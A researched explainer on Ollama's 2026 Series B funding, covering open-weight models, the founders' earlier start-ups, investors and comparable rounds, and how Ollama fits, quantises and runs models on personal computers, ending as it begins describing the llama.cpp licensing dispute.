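# Ollama's $65 million Series B and the business of running open AI models

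## What is Ollama, and what is an open model?

Ollama makes free software that runs AI models on a user's own computer. On 9 July 2026 it announced that it had raised $65 million in a Series B, usually a start-up's second large round of venture funding. According to SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer tool Ollama raises $65M to grow its platform* (2026), Theory Ventures led the round, which brought Ollama's total funding to $88 million, and the company said 8.9 million developers use its software each month.

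Ollama makes software that downloads AI models and gets them running. Other organizations, including Google, Meta and DeepSeek, train the models that made Ollama popular and publish them for anyone to download.

### Open and closed models

The models are mostly large language models, programs that take in text and produce text in reply. They process text as tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. A model calculates how likely each possible next token is given the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, also called weights, which are usually billions of numbers. The developer sets them by training the model, which means running it on an enormous body of text and adjusting the numbers until its predictions improve. Running the trained model to get output is called inference, and it happens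 every time somebody asks a question.

Parameter counts give a rough idea of what a model can do and what hardware it needs. Google's Gemma 4, a family of models that Ollama uses in its instructions, comes in five sizes, the largest with 31 billion parameters. Google tells developers that the bigger versions are generally more capable but need more processing power, memory and electricity.

After training, a model's parameters are stored as files, and anyone with those files and a powerful enough computer can run the model. An open model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT, is available only through its owner's service. Some companies offer both kinds. Google keeps its Gemini models closed, while Google's *Gemma 4* directs readers to Ollama, among other places, to download the parameters.

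"Open weight" is a more exact name for open models than the common "open source". Open-source software comes with its source code, the text its programmers wrote, and a licence that lets anyone study, change and share it. Anyone can use that code to rebuild the program. A model's parameters, or weights, are the output of training, so they resemble the finished program more than the source code. Rebuilding the model would require the training data and the training code, which developers who publish parameters often keep private. Without them, outsiders can still modify the model by training it further on new examples, but they cannot check what it originally learned from.

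An open model's licence can also restrict who may use it. Meta's licence for Llama 2, one of the first models Ollama offered, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Ollama's own program is open source in the ordinary sense because its code is public under the MIT licence, which permits almost any reuse. The founders themselves blur the distinction between open models and open source. Their funding announcement, *all aboard open models* (2026), mostly uses the term "open models" but ends with a call to drive "open-source AI" forward.

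### What a user does

Ollama's *Quickstart* shows new users how to run a model. The user installs Ollama on a Mac, Windows or Linux computer, opens a terminal (a window for typed commands) and enters `ollama run gemma4`. Ollama downloads the model if it is not already on the computer, then loads it into memory. The user can then ask a question, such as the guide's example of why the sky is blue, and type `/bye` to end the chat.

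A suffix on the model's name in the command determines which version runs. `gemma4:e2b` is a small version for modest hardware, `gemma4:12b` is larger, and `gemma4:cloud` runs in data centres through Ollama's paid cloud service. Local models run on llama.cpp, the open-source inference engine on which the founders built Ollama. They are usually quantised, meaning their parameters are stored with fewer bits to save memory.

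Ollama had no graphical chat window for its first two years. The programmer Simon Willison had long used it to run local models, and when the company added a chat window for Mac and Windows, Willison (2025) wrote in *Ollama’s new app* that an interface had been its one missing feature.

Developers also use Ollama without chatting to it. It can run in the background and answer requests from other programs through an API, a fixed format for requests between programs. Ollama began accepting requests in OpenAI's format in February 2024 and in Anthropic's in January 2026, so a developer can switch a program written for GPT or Claude to an open model, often with little rewriting. SiliconANGLE reports that many developers use Ollama as the engine behind other chat programs, so some people who depend on it may hardly notice it.

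The newest use is agents, programs in which a model takes many steps and uses tools to finish a task. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, "reads your codebase, edits files, and runs commands", according to *Claude Code*, Ollama's guide to using the agent with its software. The command `ollama launch claude` starts Anthropic's agent with an open model in place of Claude. An agent typically calls its model again after each step, so a single task can use far more tokens than a conversation.

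It also needs a better computer. When Ollama (2026) introduced the launch command, its example of a local model for coding needed about 23 gigabytes of graphics memory to work with 64,000 tokens of text at once. Most laptops don't have that much, though a top-end gaming card or a well-equipped Mac does.

To use a closed model, a developer opens an account with the owner, receives an API key (a password that identifies the account to bill) and sends each prompt over the internet to a data centre. The owner usually charges developers for each token of input and output, while people who only want to chat often pay a monthly subscription. The customer needs no special hardware and can use models far too large to run on a desktop computer, but the owner receives the prompts, sets the price and decides when to retire a model. A local model has no usage fees, and it keeps working as long as the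 user has the files and a machine that can run them. But the user has to buy that machine, and its memory limits which models will run.

### From Kitematic to Ollama

Jeff Morgan, Ollama's chief executive, and Michael Chiang, its co-founder, are Canadians who met as students at the University of Waterloo in Ontario. They started their first company, Kitematic, with a third student, Sean Li, in July 2013. They found a product on their third attempt, according to Communitech's *Kitematic joins Docker and heads to Silicon Valley*. The first was a tool that quickly set up a programmer's working environment for events such as weekend hackathons, but developers "weren't willing to pay for it", said Mike Kirkup, who directed the university's start-up programme. The founders then tried selling companies a quick way to demonstrate products to customers, which had some success, but not enough.

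The third attempt, Kitematic, built on Docker, software that packs a program with everything it needs into a unit called a container, so that it runs the same way on different machines. These containers ran on Linux, so Mac users first had to set up a simulated Linux computer. Kitematic did that automatically and replaced typed commands with buttons. A Docker manager told The Register's *Docker snacks on Mac app chaps* (2015) that getting started had taken between 30 minutes and an hour and now took about three minutes. The manager had an interest in praising Kitematic, because Docker, the company behind the container software, had just acquired it in March 2015 for an undisclosed sum. Docker said at the time that Kitematic had thousands of users and promised to keep it free and open source.

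All three founders joined Docker in San Francisco. Morgan and Chiang say their work there became Docker Desktop, which launched in 2016. They say more than ten million developers now use it.

Their next products were for Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across many servers. In January 2020 they released a Mac program for finding faults in Kubernetes applications, as Product Hunt's *Infra.app* (2020) records. A year later they were building a different product, Infra, which controlled which employees could log in to which servers and clusters. *Infra open source access management for Kubernetes*, a short notice for developers, explains that Infra created the login file each team member needed and worked with companies' existing sign-in systems, such as Google's or Okta's. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator took the company into its Winter 2021 group. Y Combinator's current directory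 entry, *Ollama*, lists the same two founders and group, so Ollama is the Infra company under a new name.

The best account of the change comes from Matt Williams, an early employee who promoted the product to developers. His *1 Year and 6 Days* (Williams, 2025) describes a company of eight people that changed direction twice. Technovangelist's *infra*, a page on Williams's website, explains why. Infra was a good idea with a small market. The team moved on to Keypair, which distributed the digital keys that staff use to log in to servers remotely, but found that companies were letting fewer and fewer employees log in that way.

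A few weeks before the team was due at a Kubernetes conference in Amsterdam in April 2023, a colleague began work on an AI tool. Morgan had already told everyone to use AI in their daily work. Williams recalls that running models locally was tempting and that the existing programs for it "were terrible". The team thought its experience with Docker and Infra would let it do better. It reused some of the old design in the new product, notably the way it stores files in layers in a central library, much as Docker does.

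Williams's account is warm even though Ollama let him go in January 2024. Its dates are less reliable, since he leaves a previous employer in 2021 on one page and in 2023 on the other. But both pages give the products in the same order, and the Y Combinator entry supports the link between Infra and Ollama.

Ollama first came out on 8 July 2023. Meta published Llama 2 ten days later, and Willison (2023) noted in *Ollama* that same day that the tool could already run it. Users could download the model from Ollama's library without an account or a waiting list. The tool was otherwise basic, with a Mac installer and a chat in the terminal. A Windows preview followed in February 2024, and the cloud service in September 2025.

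The company started in Toronto and later moved to Palo Alto. Morgan explained the move by saying that "the Bay Area is the epicentre of AI", and the company had a staff of 14 at the time of the funding round (Scott, 2026, *Kitematic founders nab $65 million USD to help devs run AI models locally with Ollama*).

Kitematic and Ollama are much the same idea. With each, the founders made it easy to install a free technology that other people had built. Tunguz, their lead investor, draws this parallel in *Ollama Series B*, presenting the company as doing for AI what the pair had done for Docker. The post leaves out two other products, Infra and Keypair, which also came from experienced founders with good advisers but didn't find enough customers.

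### The founders' case

Morgan and Chiang say they built Ollama around the principles of ownership, affordability and privacy. These principles are also a sales argument, and each applies better to a model on the user's own machine than to one in Ollama's cloud.

They use "ownership" to mean that users can keep an open model, change it and never be locked out of it. This is largely true of a downloaded model, within the terms of its licence. A developer who works only through the cloud has no copy and depends on Ollama to keep the service running. That developer is still better off than with a closed model, because the same parameters are usually available elsewhere and the developer can switch.

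The cost argument for local models is that they bring no "runaway per-token bills", so developers can experiment without worrying about usage charges. This matters most for agents, which use many tokens. Ollama adds that running an open model takes no "expensive server hardware". That is technically true even of the coding model that needs 23 gigabytes of graphics memory, but most people would consider a computer with that much expensive. Whether it is cheaper than paying per token depends on how much the owner uses it.

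Privacy is the simplest of the three. If the model runs locally, the prompt and the answer don't have to leave the machine, which appeals to hospitals and banks. The founders promise that users can carry "that same trust into the cloud", but cloud users have to rely on Ollama's conduct, much as customers of a closed model rely on its owner's. Even an enthusiast like Tunguz uses both. He says he runs 70–80% of his work on local models and sends complex tasks to the cloud.

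The principles draw on a comparison with the personal computer. Early computers were mainframes, large shared machines kept in their own rooms, before the PC put a computer on its owner's desk. Morgan told Scott that computing then became personal, "owned by you, running where you are", and that AI is now making the same shift.

The comparison with the PC works for a small model on a laptop, but less well for larger models. PC owners could write their own software from scratch, whereas few users of an open model could train one, so they depend on a handful of large developers to keep publishing. The biggest open models are also too large for a PC. When Ollama introduced its cloud, it offered "larger models that wouldn't fit on a personal computer". The only growth rate in the founders' funding announcement is also for the cloud, where they say the number of tokens has more than doubled every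 month on average.

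## Who invested, how much, and what was not disclosed?

Many start-ups spend more than they earn in their first years and cover the gap by selling new shares to venture capital firms. These firms invest money from pension funds, universities and other large investors, and profit if they can later sell the shares for more. Start-ups raise this money in rounds. A seed round usually pays for a first product, a Series A for finding a market, and a Series B for expanding a product that people already use. The letters show the order of the rounds, but no rule sets how much each one raises.

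A round normally has a lead investor. That firm negotiates the share price and other terms with the founders, often puts in the most money, and may take a seat on the board. The other investors mostly join on the same terms.

### The investors

Theory Ventures, which led Ollama's Series B, had not backed the company before. Tunguz launched the firm in 2023 to invest in early-stage software companies, and its second fund was $450 million. *Ollama in its US$65-million Series B financing* (2026), a notice from Osler, the law firm that advised Ollama, lists Benchmark, 8VC, Y Combinator, Pace Capital, 49 Palms and GTMFund as other investors in the round. Scott adds Garage Capital, an existing backer from the region where the founders went to university. Ollama's announcements don't show how much each firm invested.

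The founders also name six angel investors, people who invest their own money. Solomon Hykes founded Docker, Aaron Katz runs the database company ClickHouse, and Spencer Kimball co-founded Cockroach Labs, another database company. Quinn Slack is chief executive of Amp, Marianna Tessel sits on Cisco's board, and Michael Montano used to head engineering at Twitter. The founders list them as backers of the company as a whole, so some may have invested before the Series B.

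Hykes, Katz and Kimball know how hard it is to build a business on free software, so their support is some evidence in Ollama's favor, but they are not independent. Docker bought the first start-up of Ollama's founders, and The Org's *Peter Fenton* lists Fenton, the Benchmark partner on Ollama's board, as also a director of Docker, ClickHouse and Cockroach Labs.

### $65 million or $88 million?

Ollama raised $65 million in the new round, bringing its total funding to $88 million, according to its press release (Ollama, 2026). Most news reports gave the $65 million figure. In *all aboard open models*, the founders gave only the total, writing that "Ollama has raised $88M", and did not mention a Series B. The news site NeuronFeed mistook the total for a single round and reported an $88 million Series A led by Fenton. It also got both founders' names wrong.

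That leaves $23 million from earlier rounds. Benchmark led the Series A, and Fenton joined the board, but Ollama's announcements don't give the size or date of that round or mention a seed round. Ollama joined Y Combinator while still building Infra, its login product for servers, so some of the $23 million probably paid for work that the founders later abandoned. Ollama therefore gained its millions of users with fairly little outside money, and the Series B raised nearly three times as much as all earlier rounds combined. No later Ollama round appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

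### What the money is for

Ollama plans to spend the money on product development, computing power and key hires, Scott reports. The company has not said how it will divide the money, but a rough calculation suggests computing power will take a large share.

The new money comes to about $4.6 million for each of Ollama's 14 employees. If the company doubled its staff to 28 and each person cost $500,000 a year, including pay, taxes and office space, the staff would cost $14 million a year, and $65 million would cover that for more than four and a half years. Start-ups usually expect to spend a round faster than that, and Ollama's cloud service is the obvious place to spend the rest. Each cloud request uses graphics processors that Ollama has to buy or rent, while local users run models on their own computers and cost Ollama little beyond the download.

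The founders' plans also lean towards the cloud. They promise "seamless hybrid inference", which combines local and cloud computing, and a cloud service for whole teams. They also want to support new open models on the day of release, which helps both local and cloud users.

### Why Tunguz and Fenton invested

Tunguz was a fan of the product before he invested. In *8.9 Million AI Users*, Tunguz (2026) recalls noticing the company's llama icon on a door in Palo Alto, knocking, and becoming friends with the founders. His firm found people using Ollama to monitor electricity loads at a power plant in Finland and to check financial figures at a public company, as well as users at an American space agency and a particle accelerator. He doesn't say whether any of them pay.

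He argues in the press release that each generation of computing has produced a platform on which other products depend. He thinks open models are catching up with closed ones for most tasks, which would make the platform that runs them extremely valuable. He also expects the market to grow because AI lets every professional build their own tools.

Ollama's weak point is that customers can leave easily. Windows was a valuable platform partly because programs written for it did not run elsewhere. Ollama accepts requests in OpenAI's format, so a developer can switch to another service that does the same with little effort. The founders even advertise freedom from lock-in. Ollama has advantages that a newcomer would struggle to copy, such as its large user base and early access to new models from Google DeepMind, Mistral and other developers. These give people reasons to stay but don't make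 it hard to leave, so Ollama would have to keep working to retain them.

Fenton's case rests on a forecast that open models will soon produce most of the world's tokens. But he told TechCrunch that open versus closed is "not an either/or", according to The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers*. He thinks companies with large inference bills have a strong reason to move to open models, and can then use closed ones, such as Anthropic's, only as needed. Morgan thinks the turning point came around January 2026, when open models became good enough for agentic work such as coding.

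Both investors' firms own shares that gain value if customers and later investors accept these arguments, and Fenton also has a director's duty to the company. Their decision to invest is better evidence than their quotes, because investors normally inspect a company's accounts before a round, and Benchmark invested again after Fenton had watched the business from its board. Still, venture firms expect many of their investments to fail and rely on a few large successes, so they can sensibly back a company that will probably disappoint them. Theory Ventures has also spread its risk. Fortune (2026) reported in June 2026 that the firm had joined an $80 million financing of Sail Research, which is building an inference service for agents that work for hours at a time.

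### Other rounds in the same market

Ollama's round was small for this market. The closest comparisons are the companies behind vLLM and SGLang, two open-source inference engines. Like Ollama, these companies give away software that runs open models, but theirs is mainly for organisations that serve many users at once from data centres, whereas Ollama became known for running models on single computers.

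The creators of vLLM founded Inferact, which raised $150 million in January 2026, according to Cooley (2026), the law firm that advised it. Although this was a seed round, it was more than twice the size of Ollama's Series B. Inferact co-founder Ion Stoica also co-founded the data company Databricks and directs the Berkeley laboratory where vLLM began, according to SiliconANGLE's *Inferact launches with $150M in funding to commercialize vLLM* (2026). SGLang's creators founded RadixArk, which raised a $100 million seed round in May and lists Google, Microsoft and xAI among SGLang's users.

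Both companies were very new, so their investors were presumably paying for the founders' expertise and the engines' use in large data centres. Ollama, by contrast, had a popular product, but it originally ran on llama.cpp, an engine someone else had built.

Companies that mainly sell cloud computing have raised far more:

- Fireworks trains and runs custom models for companies such as Uber and Shopify. It raised $1.5 billion a week after Ollama's announcement, and Fireworks (2026) put its recurring revenue at $1 billion a year.
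- Modal, an AI cloud company, raised $750 million in October. Its revenue was also running at more than $1 billion a year, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn*.
- Gimlet Labs divides the work of running a model among different kinds of chip, so that each stage uses hardware that suits it. Asgar, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Announcing Gimlet's Series B*, reported raising $300 million and adding billions in contracted revenue since March.
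- DeepInfra hosts models that developers reach through an API, which makes it the nearest of the four to Ollama's cloud. Its Series B, in May, brought in $107 million, according to Sacra's *DeepInfra*.

Olix, a London company that designs chips for inference, had not shipped a system when it raised $312 million in August, according to SiliconANGLE's *Netflix co-founder backs $312M round for optical inference appliance maker Olix* (2026). Arcee AI trains open models, so it is more a possible supplier to Ollama than a rival. Arcee did not disclose the size of its September Series B, but a source told Fortune it was at least $150 million (Dina, 2026, *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*). Arcee says it built all its 2025 models for about $20 million, slightly less than Ollama had raised before July.

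Some of the gap probably reflects costs, since designing chips and filling data centres is expensive, while Ollama's early growth ran on its users' own machines. The founders may also have wanted to sell fewer shares, or investors may have offered less. Large rounds also get more press, so this list makes Ollama's round look smaller than it would beside a typical start-up's. Luminal, for example, whose software helps customers run AI models on different kinds of chip, raised only $25 million in its Series A (Bacudo, 2026, *Luminal raises USD $25 million to cut AI inference costs*).

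### The missing numbers

Ollama's announcements give no valuation, revenue, profit or loss, or number of paying customers. Outsiders can roughly estimate the valuation, but the other three are much harder to guess.

A company's valuation is the price that investors put on the whole company. If they pay $65 million for a tenth of the shares, they value the company at $650 million, including the money they have just put in. The share that Ollama's investors bought is missing, so we can't calculate its valuation this way. Valuations are available for seven of the companies above and give an idea of the usual range.

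| Company | Round in 2026 | Money raised | Valuation | Implied share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modal | Series D | $750 million | $15.75 billion | 5% |
| Fireworks | Series D | $1.505 billion | $17.5 billion | 9% |
| Olix | Series C | $312 million | $3.3 billion | 9% |
| Arcee AI | Series B | at least $150 million | $1 billion before the new money | at least 13% |
| Sail Research | Seed and Series A | $80 million | $450 million | at most 18% |
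| Inferact | Seed | $150 million | $800 million | 19% |
| RadixArk | Seed | $100 million | $400 million | 25% |

The last column assumes that every valuation except Arcee's includes the new money. If Ollama sold between 5% and 25% of its shares, the investors valued it at between $260 million and $1.3 billion. Modal and Fireworks are much bigger businesses, and companies at that stage tend to sell smaller stakes. Without them, the range narrows to roughly $260 million to $700 million. Neither range is very reliable, because seven companies are a small sample and a sought-after start-up can get an unusually high price. Venture investors usually have the right to be repaid before founders and employees receive anything from a sale, so a headline valuation tends to overstate what ordinary shares are worth.

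Revenue is far more uncertain because it depends on how many users pay. The nearly nine million "customers" Scott mentions are users of a free program. SiliconANGLE reports that cloud subscriptions cost up to $100 a month. If one user in a thousand paid that much, Ollama would take in about $11 million a year, and if one in a hundred did, about $107 million. The real share could be lower than either, and many subscribers may be on cheaper plans. The cloud's rapid growth can't be used to estimate revenue either, because the founders give a growth rate for tokens but no starting amount.

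Fireworks and Modal have made their revenue public, and a company with impressive sales has good reason to do so. Ollama has not, which is weak evidence that its revenue was still modest in July. Modest revenue would be unsurprising for a cloud service less than a year old. The evidence is weak because private American companies generally don't have to publish their accounts, and successful ones may prefer to hide their revenue from competitors.

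Ollama could be close to breaking even or losing money quickly. Fourteen salaries are a small cost for a company with this much funding, but its cloud service has a free tier, so heavier use can raise graphics processor costs without adding income. Outsiders cannot work out how long the $65 million will last without knowing how much the company loses each month.

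## How does Ollama run a model on a personal computer?

When someone types `ollama run gemma4`, a server running in the background downloads the model if it isn't already on the computer, loads it and produces the output. The terminal or chat window only passes messages to the server and displays the replies.

### Finding and downloading the model

The server first looks for the model in a folder on the user's disk. If the model isn't there, the server downloads a manifest, a short list of the model's files, from Ollama's online library. The largest file by far holds the parameters. Smaller ones contain the licence, the default settings and a template, which marks where the user's message ends and the reply should begin. Developers train each model with a particular template, and with the wrong one even a good model can ramble or fail to use its tools.

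The server names each file after its hash, a long code that depends on the file's contents. This lets the server detect damaged downloads and lets two models share a file. But in a 2026 thread on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, users complained that other tools could not easily use the hashed files, so leaving Ollama might mean downloading tens of gigabytes again. One user had written scripts to get around this. Few casual users would do the same, so the storage system is one of the few things that discourage customers from leaving.

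A short name like `gemma4` also lets Ollama decide which size and version the user gets. Its most criticised choice involved DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. DeepSeek also published small Qwen and Llama models, with "Distill" in their names, that it had trained to imitate R1. Ollama listed them all as `deepseek-r1`, and using that name alone fetched a version with 8 billion parameters, according to Sleeping Robots' *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Ollama*, a hostile blog post by a former user. Some people then said online that they were running DeepSeek-R1 at home.

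Users can run models from outside Ollama's library. Ollama's *Improved performance and model support with GGUF* (2026) explains how to import a model in GGUF, a file format that the llama.cpp project designed to hold a model's parameters and description together. Hugging Face, the main public site for open models, has many GGUF files, including versions that Ollama's library lacks.

### Fitting the model into memory

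A model runs well only if its parameters fit into fast memory. The space they need is easy to calculate:

**memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

Developers usually publish models with 16 bits per parameter. A model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 GB of memory at that precision, more than many graphics cards have. Storing each parameter in 4.5 bits reduces this to 4.5 GB.

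A common method of quantisation splits the parameters into groups of 32 and stores a 16-bit number called the scale for each group. It then replaces each parameter with a 4-bit whole number, which can take only 16 values. If the scale is 0.05, for example, a parameter of 0.137 becomes 3, and the engine later reads it back as 3 × 0.05, or 0.15. Sharing a 16-bit scale among 32 parameters adds half a bit to each, for a total of 4.5 bits per parameter.

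These rounding errors make the model slightly worse. Ollama (2026) tested this on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a sample of text. The copy in NVFP4, a newer 4-bit format from Nvidia, lost roughly half as much quality as the copy in Q4_K_M, a common format in Ollama's library. Perplexity is only a rough guide to how well a model will write code or follow instructions, but the result shows that two 4-bit copies of a model can differ in quality.

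The largest models are too big for a personal computer even after quantisation. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, so it needs 1.4 TB of memory at 4 bits per parameter. That would fill 44 of Nvidia's top gaming cards, which have 32 GB each.

Before loading a model, the server compares the memory it needs with the memory that is free. According to Ollama's documentation, the server puts the model on one graphics card if it fits, because moving data between cards takes time. Otherwise it spreads the model across all the cards. If they still don't have enough memory, it leaves some of the layers, or stages of the calculation, to the main processor and ordinary memory. The command `ollama ps` shows where the model has been loaded. In the documentation's example, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters takes up 42 GB. The formula gives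 39 GB at 4.5 bits, and the conversation and working space would account for most of the difference.

The conversation needs memory because the model keeps notes on it. For every token so far, each layer stores two sets of numbers, a key and a value, which later tokens use to find the earlier words that matter to them. Without this store, the key-value cache, the model would have to process the whole conversation again for each new token. Its size in bytes is:

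**2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × tokens × bytes per number**

The 2 stands for the key and the value. Heads are parts of a layer that detect different relationships between words, and the head size is how many numbers each stores. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128. At 2 bytes per number, each token takes 131,072 bytes. A conversation of 8,192 tokens needs about 1.1 GB, and the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens needs about 17 GB, nearly four times as much as the quantised parameters. A guide on DEV Community gives similar figures of about 1 GB and 16 GB.

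Hardware Corner's *What Is Context Length in LLMs and How It Impacts Your VRAM* measured how much memory Qwen3 30B used on an Nvidia RTX Pro 6000. With flash attention, a method that saves working memory, usage rose from 19 GB at 16,000 tokens to 30 GB at 131,000. The formula also predicts a rise of about 11 GB. At the longer length, storing the cache at 8 bits cut the total to 24 GB, and storing it at 4 bits cut it to 21 GB. The formula overestimates memory use for models in which some layers remember only recent tokens.

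To save memory, Ollama limits conversation length by default. Ollama's *Context length* lists limits of about 4,000 tokens on graphics cards with less than 24 GB of memory, 32,000 on cards with 24 to 48 GB, and 256,000 above that. Ollama recommends at least 64,000 for agents and coding tools. If a user with an ordinary gaming card starts a coding agent without changing this setting, the model may lose track of its instructions and seem stupid. Commenters on Hacker News remember people blaming models for problems caused by the default limit.

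### Producing the answer

Once the model is in memory, the server turns the prompt into tokens. The model can process many prompt tokens at once because they are all known in advance, but it has to write the reply one token at a time because each token depends on the one before.

Writing is slow because the processor has to read the model's parameters from memory again for every token. With a single user, this reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, which sets a rough speed limit:

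**tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token**

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data the processor can read from memory each second. It ranges from under 100 GB a second for ordinary PC memory to well over 1,000 GB a second on the fastest gaming cards. The table assumes 400 GB a second, which is typical of a powerful laptop, and 4.5 bits per parameter.

| Model | Parameters | Memory for parameters | Read per token | Speed limit |
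|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 4.5 GB | 4.5 GB | 89 tokens a second |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 20 GB | 1.7 GB | 237 tokens a second |
| Ripple Preview | 65 billion | 37 GB | 37 GB | 11 tokens a second |

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is the fastest of these even though it is four times the size of the Llama model. It is a mixture of experts, a model that divides many of its parameters into groups called experts and uses only a few groups for each token. All 35 billion parameters must fit in memory, but the processor reads only about 3 billion for each token. Ripple Preview, a coding model that Ollama added in November 2026, uses every parameter for every token. Real speeds are lower than these limits because the processor also reads the conversation's cache and rarely gets the full memory bandwidth.

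By the same formula, splitting a model between a graphics card and ordinary memory makes it much slower. Suppose the computer must read all 20 GB of a model's parameters for each token. A card with a bandwidth of 1,000 GB a second could produce up to 50 tokens a second. If half the model is in ordinary memory with a bandwidth of 80 GB a second, the limit falls to about 7.

Models process prompt tokens much faster than they generate new ones. In March 2026, Ollama reported that Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on a Mac could process 1,851 prompt tokens a second and generate 134. At those speeds, an 8,300-token prompt takes about four and a half seconds to process, and a 500-token reply takes slightly less time to generate. But an agent resends the whole conversation at every step, including the files it has read. Over thirty steps, reprocessing that prompt would take more than two minutes. Ollama's engine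 for Macs avoids most of this by saving the model's state just before each reply and at other points where the conversation might branch, so it only has to process new tokens.

Another technique can produce more than one token each time the model's parameters are read. A small add-on guesses several tokens ahead, and the main model checks them all in one reading. RSS Parrot's *Blog · Ollama*, an automatic copy of the company's announcements, says this made Gemma 4 up to 90% faster with coding agents on Macs. The speedup depends on how often the guesses are right, and code is fairly predictable.

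Other programs use the same server. It listens on port 11434, a numbered channel for connections, and by default accepts requests only from the same computer. A chat program or coding agent sends the model's name and the conversation to this port and receives the reply as the model generates it. Owners can open the port to a network, which has left some servers exposed to the internet. After the last request, the server keeps the model in memory for five minutes in case another arrives, then frees the space.

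### Which engine Ollama uses now

The engine is the part of the software that does these calculations. Ollama has changed engines more than once, so older descriptions are often wrong. Current versions use llama.cpp for GGUF models on all systems and an engine built on Apple's MLX framework for some models on newer Macs.

In May 2025 Ollama announced its own engine to replace llama.cpp, at first for models that handle images as well as text. The new engine still used GGML, the library of mathematical operations that llama.cpp is built on. A file in Ollama's code from February 2026 shows that the project still included copies of both llama.cpp and GGML, with a small set of its own changes (Ollama, 2026).

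Ollama went back to llama.cpp with version 0.30 in June 2026. According to the pre-release notes quoted in PenguinPulse's *Ollama v0.30.0-rc17 Shifts to llama.cpp, GGUF, Adds MLX for Apple Silicon* (2026), Ollama would support llama.cpp directly "instead of building on top of GGML". The file that packages Ollama for one version of Linux, *ollama 0.30.10.ebuild*, builds llama.cpp's own server program in versions for Nvidia cards, AMD cards and Vulkan, a graphics standard that works with many makes of card. Ollama's server now manages the models and passes the calculations to llama.cpp's server.

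Ollama added MLX in a preview in March 2026. Apple designed MLX to take advantage of the memory that the main processor and graphics processor share on its chips. Ollama's developers still write much of the engine around MLX themselves. Releasebot's *Ollama Release Notes* (2026) lists updates to both llama.cpp and MLX in November, so neither is about to replace the other. Some models now come to Macs first. Inkling 2 Mini, for instance, ran only on Apple's chips when Ollama released it in November.

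### How fast is it?

Few good tests compare Ollama with its competitors. Most of the company's own figures compare a new version with an old one. Version 0.30 was up to 20% faster than its predecessor with Gemma 4 26B in the Q4_K_M format on an Nvidia RTX 5090. Six days later, Ollama reported another gain of up to 20% for its MLX engine, averaged over ten runs with an 8,300-token prompt. The original MLX comparison is harder to interpret. Ollama tested the new engine with a model in NVFP4 and the old one with a model in Q4_K_M, so some of the improvement may have come from the change of format.

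A critical post on Sleeping Robots cites community tests in which llama.cpp produced 161 tokens a second and Ollama 89 on the same machine. The post doesn't name the machine or the model, and it describes an engine that Ollama has since replaced. Both programs now run GGUF models on the same engine, so a large difference in speed probably comes from Ollama using an older copy of llama.cpp or different settings. The same applies to LM Studio, a rival desktop program that also uses llama.cpp.

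Settings can affect a model's speed more than the choice of program. In a July 2026 discussion of Ollama's funding announcement, one commenter reported making Gemma 4 31B more than seven times faster on a laptop by adjusting llama.cpp's options, including those that control guessing tokens ahead. Ollama gives users fewer options to adjust.

The gap should be much larger when many people share a model. An engine can read the parameters once and use them to produce a token for each of several requests, which is called batching. *Bench360* (2025) measured this on an Nvidia L4, a modest data-centre card, using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters at 16 bits. A single request on that card can get at most about 20 tokens a second, according to the speed formula. SGLang produced a total of 141 tokens a second with 16 simultaneous requests and 228 with 32. Doubling the requests therefore raised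 its total output by 62%, but slowed each user's reply by about a fifth. vLLM produced 133 and 191 tokens a second in the same tests, but was faster than SGLang on a more powerful A30 card.

The fastest engine for one user may not be the fastest for a hundred. *Inference Validation for Regulated AI* (2026) compared vLLM with TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's engine, running Qwen3 8B at 8 bits on an Nvidia L40S with default settings. TensorRT-LLM was 35% faster with one request at a time, while vLLM was 19% faster with 100 at a time. A speed test on a single chat is therefore a poor guide to how Ollama would perform in an office where many people use it at once.

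No 2026 test appears to compare Ollama with vLLM or SGLang on stated hardware, but Ollama's design gives a good idea of the result. By default, it handles one request per model at a time and queues up to 512 more. If ten colleagues each ask for 500 tokens from a model that writes 50 a second, the last waits 90 seconds for the reply to start. The owner can allow more requests at once, but the memory needed for conversations grows in proportion, according to Ollama's documentation. Four conversations of 32,000 tokens with Llama 3.1 8B would need about 17 GB. rockyrunnr's *Finding the Performance Cliff*, a personal test of up to ten parallel requests to a 30-billion-parameter model, found that the extra conversation caches could fill the computer's memory and force it to use the much slower disk.

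vLLM avoids much of this waste by giving each conversation memory in small blocks as it grows. It also lets new requests join a batch that is already running, and it can divide a large model among several graphics cards. *Flama* (2026), a paper on a programming framework that uses vLLM, says Ollama "aims lower and hits its target", which is to download, quantise and serve models locally. Ollama is improving at shared use, though. In November 2026 its Mac engine gained the ability to serve several requests at once, as did some kinds of GGUF model that had previously handled only one.

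The choice of tool therefore depends mostly on who will use it:

- **Ollama** suits people who want a working model quickly, and developers whose programs need a model to connect to. Many other programs support it without any setup.
- **llama.cpp** suits people who want control over every setting, unusual quantisations or the newest features, particularly on hardware that can only just run the model.
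- **LM Studio** suits people who prefer a graphical program with visible settings and model files in a folder they choose. It can answer other programs too, but it isn't fully open source.
- **vLLM and SGLang** suit organisations that serve many users from data-centre hardware and have someone to look after it.

### The dispute over llama.cpp

Many programmers dislike Ollama, mainly because of how it has treated llama.cpp. Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp in March 2023, four months before Ollama came out. He chose the MIT licence, which Ollama also uses. The licence's main condition is that the copyright and permission notice "shall be included in all copies or substantial portions of the Software".

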